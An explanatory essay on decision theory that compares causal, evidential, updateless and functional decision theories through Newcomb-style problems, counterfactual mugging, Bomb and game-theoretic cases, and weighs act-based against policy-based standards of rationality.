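# Criteria for good decision procedures in updateless and multi-agent settings

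## Decision procedures and the problems used to test them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In most everyday choices, the circumstances do not depend on how the agent reasons, just as the chance of rain does not depend on how someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. The main theories recommend the same act in such cases. They disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent will do and has acted on the prediction, and when an agent, having learned something, prefers an act that it would earlier have wanted to rule out.

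A decision procedure is a function from an agent's beliefs, values and options to an act, possibly a randomised one. The philosopher Robert Nozick opened the first of two disputes about decision procedures in 1969, when he published a puzzle now known as Newcomb's problem. The second took much of its present form around 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members were interested in how an AI should make decisions.

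### Acts, policies and expected utility

An act is what the agent does on a single occasion. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, so an agent with two possible observations and two acts open to it after each has four policies. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it receives some piece of information, and to evaluate something ex ante is to evaluate it from the prior.

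The agent also needs a scale for how much it wants each outcome. Positions on that scale are utilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to construct one from preferences among holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would as soon have Bangkok for certain as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must lie at 3/4. The lottery's value is an average of its prizes in which each prize counts in proportion to its chance, and that average is the lottery's expected utility. For an act a the formula is

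EU(a) = Σ P(h if a) · U(h)

where h runs over the ways things might turn out, U(h) is the utility of each, and P(h if a) is the probability of h if the agent does a. In all the problems below, dollars stand for units of utility, so the second thousand is worth as much as the first.

Nearly everyone in these disputes accepts the orthodox view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat the rival theories as competing interpretations of the word "if" in the expected utility formula. Newcomb's problem is the standard test for distinguishing these interpretations.

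### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque box ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box holds.

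One-boxers find the million 99% of the time, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers find it 1% of the time, so they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. At these stakes, one-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

If the contents of the opaque box are held fixed, the agent always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is not there, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing.

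Evidential decision theory (EDT) sides with the averages. It takes P(h if a) to be an ordinary conditional probability, that is, how likely h is once one learns that the agent does a. Write X = x for what the agent has observed, E for expected value, and "argmax over a" for the act that makes the expression after it largest. The rule is

EDT(x) = argmax over a of E(U | A = a, X = x)

Causal decision theory (CDT) sides with the fixed contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it, outcomes must depend on the act causally, and a merely evidential link does not count. The rule is

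CDT(x) = argmax over a of E(U | do(A = a), X = x)

The notation do(A = a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, stands for an intervention. To intervene is to set the act to a, work out everything that the act causes, and leave the rest of the world as it was. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves the prediction unchanged.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) contrasts EDT and CDT by the data each would need. EDT needs only records of what similar agents chose in Newcomb's problem and what they received. These would show one-boxers leaving with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes. CDT needs a randomised trial in which an experimenter assigns the acts and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. The full boxes would then be spread evenly across the two groups and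 the two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer, so a CDT agent two-boxes.

EDT assigns no value to an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent already certain of two-boxing would two-box. The usual verdict that EDT one-boxes assumes that the agent has some doubt about its own choice.

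### Choosing after the facts are in

CDT and EDT are both updateful, meaning that they select the act that is best given everything the agent has learned. Newcomb's problem does not reveal this feature, but the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, tests it. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent looks before choosing. The predictor, again 99% accurate, fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

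Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. CDT and EDT agree that it should take both boxes. The agent knows the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But an agent who reasons this way will rarely see a full box. With two possible observations there are four policies, and their average earnings differ enormously.

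| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the policy in the third row. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, both would accept a binding commitment to one-box on seeing the million if someone offered it before the prediction.

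In some other versions of the problem, the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone, and this prediction is not conditional on what the agent sees. An agent who one-boxes only when the box is empty would then falsify every prediction, so nobody could predict that agent with 99% accuracy. Predicting the agent's response to one particular observation avoids this.

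Counterfactual mugging produces the same conflict. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has landed heads. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, while a policy of refusing is worth $0. This assumes a perfect predictor, but paying remains the better policy if she is right more than 55% of the time. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse when asked, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

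### Updateless rules

The computer engineer Wei Dai designed updateless decision theory (UDT) with cases like this in mind. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) models counterfactual mugging as a short computer program, with a prize of $10,000 instead of $1,000. Dai takes the position of a decision algorithm and considers what would follow from each output it could return on a given input. Any process that runs the same algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, on the same input gets the same output. A predictor who accurately works out what the agent would do is running something of that kind. The algorithm therefore scores each possible output by its effects across all the ways the world might be, including those that its observation has excluded, and weights them by the prior.

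McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states two versions formally. In UDT 1.0 the score of act a on observation x is

EU(a; x) = Σ M(x, a, h) · U(h)

and the agent performs the act with the highest score. Here h runs over complete histories of the world, and M(x, a, h) is the probability, by the agent's prior, that h would be the actual history if the algorithm returned a on input x. In counterfactual mugging the observation is "heads". Returning "pay" on heads loses $100 in half the histories and wins $1,000 in the other half, so the score is 450 and the agent pays.

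UDT 1.1 applies the same calculation to whole policies. The score of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ M(π, h) · U(h)

and the agent finds the policy with the highest score, then performs whatever act that policy assigns to x. No observation enters into the scoring, so an agent could do all of it once, in advance, and afterwards look up the answer.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 usually agree, but they can choose differently when the best response to one observation depends on how the agent would respond to another. Imagine one copy of the agent in a red room and another in a blue room, each choosing between "stag" and "hare". If both choose stag, they earn 4 in total. Otherwise, they earn 1 in total for each copy that chose hare. Under UDT 1.0, the copy in the red room must estimate what the algorithm returns in the blue room. If it puts the chance of stag there at 10%, then stag scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 =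 1.3 and hare scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. It chooses hare, and if the other copy reasons the same way, they earn 2. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and selects "stag in both rooms", which earns 4. The names come from the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski describes the gain from version 1.1 as the ability to "hunt stag with itself".

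An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations, and often the best policy does. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns points for accuracy. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would announce the same numbers. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* states that the updateful and updateless methods yield identical policies in normal problems. The two methods give different policies only when what the agent receives in one case depends on what it would do in another.

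M is the weak point in both formulas. Dai calls it a "mathematical intuition" and assumes that the agent has one. To compute M, the agent would need probabilities for facts that calculation alone could settle, such as what its own algorithm returns, and Dai lists how to handle that uncertainty as an open problem.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds a causal calculation to these ideas. The agent intervenes, as in CDT, but on the output of its decision function rather than on its physical act. Anything that depends on that function, including an accurate prediction or the choice of an identical twin, changes with it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe FDT as an updateless form of CDT that uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one.

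### Two games

Newcomb's predictor has no interests that matter to the problem, whereas every party in a game has payoffs and chooses with the others in mind. The tables below give the row player's payoff first.

The prisoner's dilemma offers each of two players the choice to cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

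Whatever the other player does, defecting brings a player 1 more than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would take each player from 1 to 2. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

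The theories disagree when the opponent is an exact copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) work through that case with these same payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A CDT agent supposes that the copy will cooperate with some fixed probability p. Cooperating then yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each receives 1. A UDT agent reasons that one algorithm determines both acts, so the only possible outcomes are 2 for each or 1 for each, and it cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates. Cooperation still does better against an imperfect copy that matches the agent's act 90% of the time, averaging 1.8 compared with 1.2 for defection. The advantage disappears only when the match rate falls to 75%.

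This case also shows that whether an agent updates is a separate question from which kind of dependence matters. MacDermott and colleagues define an updateless CDT, which intervenes on the agent's policy and sets observations aside. It one-boxes in both Newcomb problems, because the agent's policy was in place before the prediction and physically influenced it. It still defects against a twin, because there is no observation to set aside and a physical change to one player's policy doesn't change the other's.

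In Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

If the players do not randomise, Chicken has two Nash equilibria. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 10/11 and gets an average payoff of about 1.8. The three outcomes in the table other than the crash are all Pareto improvements on it, but none is a Pareto improvement on another, so Pareto comparisons don't help decide who should yield.

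Calculating expected utility does not settle the choice either. If a driver treats the other's choice as independent of their own, going straight has higher expected utility than swerving only if the other driver's chance of swerving exceeds 10/11. The driver needs that probability to do the calculation, and the other driver is trying to work out the corresponding probability at the same time. Each would like to be known as someone who never swerves, but if both act on that wish, they collide.

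### Where the theories part

Three of the four problems in the next table appear in the comparison by MacDermott and colleagues. The entries for counterfactual mugging follow from the rules already stated.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, large box full | Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Take both | Take both | Refuse | Defect |
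| **EDT** | Take one | Take both | Refuse | Cooperate |
| **UDT 1.0 and 1.1** | Take one | Take one | Pay | Cooperate |
| **FDT** | Take one | Take one | Pay | Cooperate |

Supporters and critics of one-boxing agree on the payoffs in these entries. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that almost everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with a million and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000. He still considers taking both rational, because at the moment of choosing it guarantees $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the same payoffs as their main reason for calling one-boxing rational, and they reject the traditional reply that such problems reward irrational people.

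Two-boxers can appeal to dominance, the principle that one should not choose an act if some alternative is sometimes better and never worse, with the rest of the world held constant. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the theories disagree about what to hold constant. A causal theorist holds the prediction constant while varying the act, whereas a functional theorist holds constant the link between prediction and act, in which case two-boxing leaves the agent worse off. Each theory's recommendations satisfy its own version of dominance, so dominance alone cannot establish which theory is right. Arguing that one row of the table is right and another wrong requires a standard for judging decision procedures, and that standard must be defended on grounds other than the verdicts it is meant to justify.

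## Judging each act by what the agent now knows

Many philosophers treat rationality as a property of single acts. On their view, an act is rational if it is the best one available given what the agent believes and wants when choosing. How the agent came to face the choice matters only if it affects those beliefs and wants.

People who disagree about many other things hold some form of this view. David Lewis and James Joyce relied on it to defend CDT. William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz use it against FDT. According to Abram Demski's account of their conversations, Daniel Herrmann accepts it for acts and regards updateless theories as answers to a separate question about policies. A supporter of EDT can hold it too, because EDT also takes all the agent's observations as given.

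### The dominance argument

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. If the choice cannot affect the contents, the agent does not need to know how good the predictor is. Supporters of this argument sometimes add a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes the agent well. Whatever the friend sees, they will hope that the agent takes both.

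Arguments of this form go wrong when the act influences the circumstances. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather have spent the week at the beach. Her mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether she passes. Dominance therefore requires the circumstances to be independent of the act, and the theories disagree about what kind of independence is needed. A causal theorist requires only that the act have no effect on the box's contents. An evidential theorist also requires that the act be no evidence about them. In Newcomb's problem the act is very good evidence, so the argument gives an evidential theorist no reason to take both boxes.

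CDT and EDT agree once the agent can see what is in the boxes. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) expresses this shared ground as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of the situation and of each act's outcome to choose the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT both satisfy it, but FDT violates it by leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem. MacAskill anticipates the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

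### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers standardly taunt two-boxers by asking why, if two-boxing is rational, the people who do it end up poor. Lewis took the taunt as the title of his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It was already missing when they chose, because the predictor had kept it for people she expected to choose irrationally.

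Joyce develops the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a variant of the problem. A psychologist offers people $1,000, having already paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and has $1,000,000, while Rachel accepts and has $1,000. When Irene asks why she didn't refuse too, Rachel answers that her account was empty, so refusing would have left her with nothing. Rachel can wish she were the sort of person the psychologist rewards, without conceding that refusing the money would have been a good idea.

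Suppose 10,000 one-boxers and 10,000 two-boxers face Newcomb's predictor, who is right 99% of the time. The million goes to 9,900 of the one-boxers and 100 of the two-boxers. Among people with a full box, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Yet one-boxers average $990,000 overall and two-boxers $11,000. Lewis and Joyce compare one-boxers and two-boxers who had the same opportunity, that is, whose boxes had the same contents, whereas the taunt relies on the averages for all one-boxers and all two-boxers.

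With this reply, two-boxers can explain why they end up poorer without conceding a mistake. It is a consistent answer to the taunt, but it depends on holding the contents of the box fixed. One-boxers reject that assumption, so the reply gives them no new reason to change sides.

### Blackmail and Bomb

Critics of FDT have looked for cases in which a disposition that usually benefits the agent has a terrible result on a particular occasion. Schwarz gives one in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim, but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane, because the demand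 has arrived and the victim can no longer avoid receiving it. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

MacAskill's case, known as Bomb, has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "Right" and planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

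CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box because, if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and the box would almost certainly have been empty.

FDT's policy of always taking the left box looks excellent ex ante. An agent that follows it dies with probability 10⁻²⁴, so its expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ times the dollar value it places on its life. An agent that always takes the right box loses $100. Taking the right box is therefore the better policy only for an agent that values its life at more than $10²⁶. For someone who values their life at $10 million, always taking the left box costs an average of $10⁻¹⁷.

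An obvious compromise is to take the left box when it is empty and pay when there is a bomb in it. Whether this works depends on what the simulated agent sees, which the original story doesn't specify. The table gives the expected loss for an agent that values its life at $10 million.

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty left box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the left box | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
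| Left box if empty, right box if there is a bomb | About $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Always take the right box | $100 | $100 |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the compromise is the best policy. The predictor then expects "Left" and almost never plants a bomb, and if she errs, the agent pays. A commenter makes this point in the discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adding that UDT would also pay on seeing the bomb, so the case is no objection to UDT. The theories conflict only if the prediction concerns what the agent does when it sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) stipulates that it does, so an agent that follows the compromise nearly always finds a bomb and pays.

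### How well the defence of the left box holds up

Defenders of FDT accept the arithmetic for the stipulated version and conclude that the agent should take the left box. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) stresses that agents who would take it almost never see a bomb. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling airline passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski, replying to MacAskill, gives the analogy of a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational.

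Both comparisons involve people who chose before they knew the outcome. A passenger who learned at the gate that the plane had a fatal fault would not board, however safe flying is on average. The agent in Bomb is in that passenger's position, because it knows about the bomb and can still walk away for $100. The comparisons do show that the death of one left-taker would not discredit an earlier decision to become a left-taker. But to conclude that the agent should carry out that decision once it sees the bomb, defenders need the further premise that an agent should keep choosing by its prior even after it learns the facts.

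Demski does hold that premise, at least for problems of this kind. He points out that if the description included only the two boxes and their known contents, the decision problem would be unchanged for CDT and EDT but completely different for FDT. The story also includes other ways the agent's situation could have turned out, and he thinks the agent's choice should take account of them. MacAskill thinks these possibilities stop mattering when the agent learns that they are not actual, and changing the odds or the stakes will not resolve this disagreement.

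Another defence is that the agent does not know there is a bomb. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), the simulated agent has the same observations as the real one, so an agent that sees a bomb cannot tell which of the two it is. If it is the simulated one, taking the left box kills nobody and saves its real counterpart $100.

This would make taking the left box far less strange, but it depends on details that FDT's verdict does not need. A commenter on the same essay replaces the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain, which leaves no simulated agent to be confused with, and FDT apparently still recommends the left box. The defence also requires the simulated agent to care about somebody else's $100. Even if it does, and a life is worth $10 million, an agent that treats its choice as separate from its counterpart's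 should take the left box only if it is more than 99.999% sure of being simulated. An agent disposed to pay would see the bomb about as often in reality as in simulation, so it should put the chance of being simulated near one half, and pay. Only an agent already disposed to take the left box can treat the sight of the bomb as near-proof that it is in a simulation.

Defenders do better when they attack Guaranteed Payoffs directly. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. The driver is an excellent judge of character and will help only someone who will pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once safely in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it. A hitchhiker who follows the principle will therefore probably die in the desert. Several replies to MacAskill cite this case as a reason to doubt that the principle is a basic constraint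 on any decision theory.

The hitchhiker case makes the principle less obvious, but it doesn't justify taking the left box. Hitchhikers who would pay have to do so nearly every time they are stranded, and each survives but loses $1,000. Agents who would take the left box almost never encounter the bomb, but the few who do are killed. Someone could reasonably pay the driver and refuse to take the left box, and neither Guaranteed Payoffs nor FDT fits both choices.

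### Other objections to FDT

Bomb assumes FDT's central idea, that a prediction can depend on the agent's decision function. MacAskill also questions that idea, because most ways of predicting people do not involve running their reasoning. For example, a predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and English people both. The prediction then does not depend on the agent's choice, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is the correct choice. The reply seems right for agents who know their own nationality, and even EDT would recommend both boxes if the choice told such an agent nothing more about the contents. The reply is less convincing if the predictor relies on a trait that agents cannot detect in themselves. The choice is then still evidence about the box, and one-boxers may still average $990,000.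 Anyone who favors one-boxing because of that average has as much reason to take one box as before, yet FDT recommends taking both.

MacAskill also imagines a series of physical processes, each slightly more like a predictor than the last. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Commenters replied that every maximising rule has such switches, as when a small change in price makes one hotel a better choice than another. But the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches, whereas in Newcomb's problem FDT's comparison would jump from a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing to a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing. A defender could smooth the jump by letting dependence come in degrees, but would then have to explain what the degrees are.

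That account would first need a criterion for when two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and vice versa. The two machines perform the same calculation if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different calculations if it means "negative". He concludes that the physical facts alone do not determine which algorithm a process runs, and so do not determine what FDT recommends. The 2021 defence replies that both machines work out the same sum and one of them just adds a step. This may resolve the calculator example, but MacAskill's wider worry is that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process counts as running very many algorithms at once.

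Schwarz objects that FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returned something other than what it does return, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a falsehood. If the function returns "one box", supposing that it returned "both" implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million. Yudkowsky and Soares list the treatment of such suppositions as an open problem, and Demski calls the difficulty grave. He first argued that CDT has the same problem, because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument.

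Schwarz adds a case called Procreation, in which an FDT agent fares worse even though nobody predicted its choice. The agent is sure that having children would make its life miserable, though it would still prefer a miserable life to not existing. Its father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the father would probably have had none, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and is happier. One reader objected that the story becomes contradictory when repeated through every generation, and Schwarz replied that the link between father and child is only probable. FDT only improves the agent's chance of having been born, and anyone deliberating about children has already been born.

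### Good acts and good dispositions

MacAskill suspects that FDT and CDT are answers to different questions. He distinguishes the criterion for what makes an act right from the procedure an agent should follow. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would lose to one who followed rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. MacAskill reads much of what Yudkowsky and Soares write as a claim about the best procedure to run, whereas CDT and EDT were meant as criteria for acts.

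MacAskill proposes to evaluate everything by global expected utility theory, which he defines as the view that the right act, rule, character or anything else is the one that maximises expected utility. In the causal version, which he favours, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example if other people can tell who is cooperative and choose their partners accordingly. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling the cooperative act irrational and the disposition that produced it rational, because they are different things, and he does not call the result rational irrationality.

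Others make a similar distinction. Cole Wyeth regards action theory and policy theory as distinct fields. According to Demski, Herrmann holds that CDT and EDT concern the best act, while UDT concerns the best policy. Under this distinction, the transparent Newcomb problem has two correct answers, one about the best act and one about the best policy.

Schwarz shows that an agent can have many of the useful dispositions without giving up CDT, if its values are different. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares as much about the other's payoff as about their own will add the two together. Against a cooperator, cooperating then scores 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting scores 3 + 0 = 3. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2, so cooperation is the dominant act. Similarly, a blackmail victim with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and a blackmailer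 who knows this has no reason to try. To build a successful agent for the actual world, Schwarz would give it values like these. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

Separating the two questions avoids contradiction, but it means that no agent can reliably have the best disposition and also perform the best act, because being disposed to pay the driver largely consists in paying when the time comes. The 2025 defence of FDT goes further and denies any difference between being a one-boxer and taking one box. On MacAskill's view, the hitchhiker in town should keep the money if possible, so the most useful disposition for a hitchhiker to have is one that is hard to abandon on reaching town.

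### Earlier and later selves

Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality (2015) holds that what it is rational for an agent to think or do at a time depends only on the agent's state at that time. On this view, the agent should treat its beliefs about its own past and future attitudes as it would treat beliefs about other people's attitudes. This makes it much less odd that an agent should want to bind its later self and that the later self would do well to escape the constraint. Hedden is motivated partly by puzzles about personal identity. If one person could split into two, it might be unclear whether either was the original, and Hedden thinks we should be able to say what it is rational to believe without first settling that question.

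On this view, an earlier self can inform a later one but has no authority over it. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, the agent hopes that it will pay if the coin lands heads. After heads, that hope counts no more than another person's wish. The agent may take it into account, and may be unable to ignore it if the earlier self signed a contract, but without a contract the hope gives the agent no reason to hand over $100. The policy of refusing still forgoes $450 on average. A time-slice theorist can compare this to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between strangers, where two people who each choose well by CDT's standard can end up with less than they might have had.

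Demski rejected this way of separating acts from policies in 2026. He argues that an agent is centrally a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set those decisions against each other. Advice about single acts can do this in the transparent Newcomb problem. Under such advice, the agent should accept a binding commitment before the prediction, but if none was available, it should take both boxes on seeing the million. The earlier self therefore has reason to restrain the later one, which has reason to resist. Hedden can accept this description but deny that it counts against his view, since he doesn't require one person's selves at different times to agree any more than he requires different people to agree.

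## Judging a whole procedure by its average results

Another standard applies to the whole decision procedure. On this view, a procedure is good if it earns high expected utility across a broad class of problems, and an act is rational if the best procedure would produce it. If the best procedure takes only one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, then taking one box is rational, even though the agent can see that taking both would bring $1,000 more.

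In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene compares this kind of assessment to a drug trial. A pharmacologist varies the treatment, keeps everything else the same and records who recovers. A decision theorist can do something similar in a thought experiment, measuring average payoff instead of recovery. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. If experimenters vary the act and hold fixed whatever the act does not cause, two-boxing brings $1,000 more. If they instead vary the agent's decision theory, the predictor responds to the difference, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. The same is true when the boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing in that case, so both fall short by this test.

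Greene's reason for varying the theory is that rationality ought to help. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, information and luck, and one regularly does better, it would be odd to say that the other does worse because it is more rational. Greene also draws on a game described by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who rely on it choose at random and match half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads". If 80% said it, two strangers would match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

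A trial needs facts about what would happen, but a decision problem often describes only what the agent believes. In Nozick's original text, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, which doesn't establish who actually gets rich. Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the real chances and works out the average payoffs on that assumption. He also assumes that ideal agents have unlimited time and computing power. Otherwise a theory might do badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice, just as a flu treatment fails on patients who do not have flu.

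Several philosophers had proposed success-first theories before Greene, and he finds a gap in each.

- David Gauthier (1986) tells agents to follow the plan that would have been best at some earlier time, but does not specify the time. If it falls after the prediction, the agent takes both boxes.
- Edward McClennen (1990) uses the time at which the agent actually resolved to follow a plan. Someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already on the table has made no resolution, and takes both.
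- Christopher Meacham (2010) needs no actual resolution. His agents follow the strategy to which they would have bound themselves on the basis of their initial probabilities. If binding matters only through its effects, it helps only when the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, the agent should bind itself to one-boxing if the chance of this exceeds 0.1%. Greene doubts that an agent stripped of all its evidence could assign such a chance.

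Greene's own causal version has a related limit. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory cannot have influenced the predictor. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. Yet one-boxers are still richer on average, so average payoffs do not settle the case without a further view about which kinds of dependence count. FDT supplies such a view, and Greene suggests that it may solve the problem he finds in Meacham's theory.

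### Which problems count

Yudkowsky uses an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option to show why only some problems should count. This agent does badly in most problems. But a predictor could offer a million dollars only to agents who choose alphabetically, and then an agent who weighed the consequences of each option would do worse. If every conceivable problem counted, no procedure could beat all the others, because someone could always describe a predictor who punishes it.

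Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit the comparison to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Even the alphabetical agent would be rewarded if its options were labelled "one box" and "two boxes". They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of fairness. Greene similarly requires that rewards not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory, but he suspects that no theory is best in every acceptable experiment.

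Nozick's original problem is not quite fair by this definition. In a footnote, he has the predictor leave the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes one box because of a coin toss then earns less than an agent that does so after reflection. Later writers usually avoid this by assuming that the predictor can foresee the toss or that the agent has no coin.

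The boundary between one problem and another is also unclear. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude a case in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on behaviour in a different problem. But if the same agent will face both the mind reader and Newcomb's predictor, one could treat the two as a single problem, in which two-boxers would average $1,011,000 and one-boxers $990,000. An FDT agent that knew about both encounters would take both boxes, so the combined problem is not a counterexample to FDT.

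Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case, in which any agent that does the same as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, is punished. Fiona always loses, while an agent with a different theory might escape. The problem seems to meet the definition of fairness because the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but intuitively it is rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares think the proper comparison would have a CDT agent try to differ from a copy of itself, but they do not know how to convert problems in this way in general.

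Decision theories also differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they allow payoffs to depend on. Yudkowsky argued that CDT is unbeatable when payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. His timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that still updates on observations, was meant to succeed in a wider class of problems. According to Arbital, payoffs in this class may depend on what the agent would do given the observations it actually receives. Updateless theories are meant to succeed in a still wider class, where payoffs may depend on how the agent would respond to any observation, including one it never makes.

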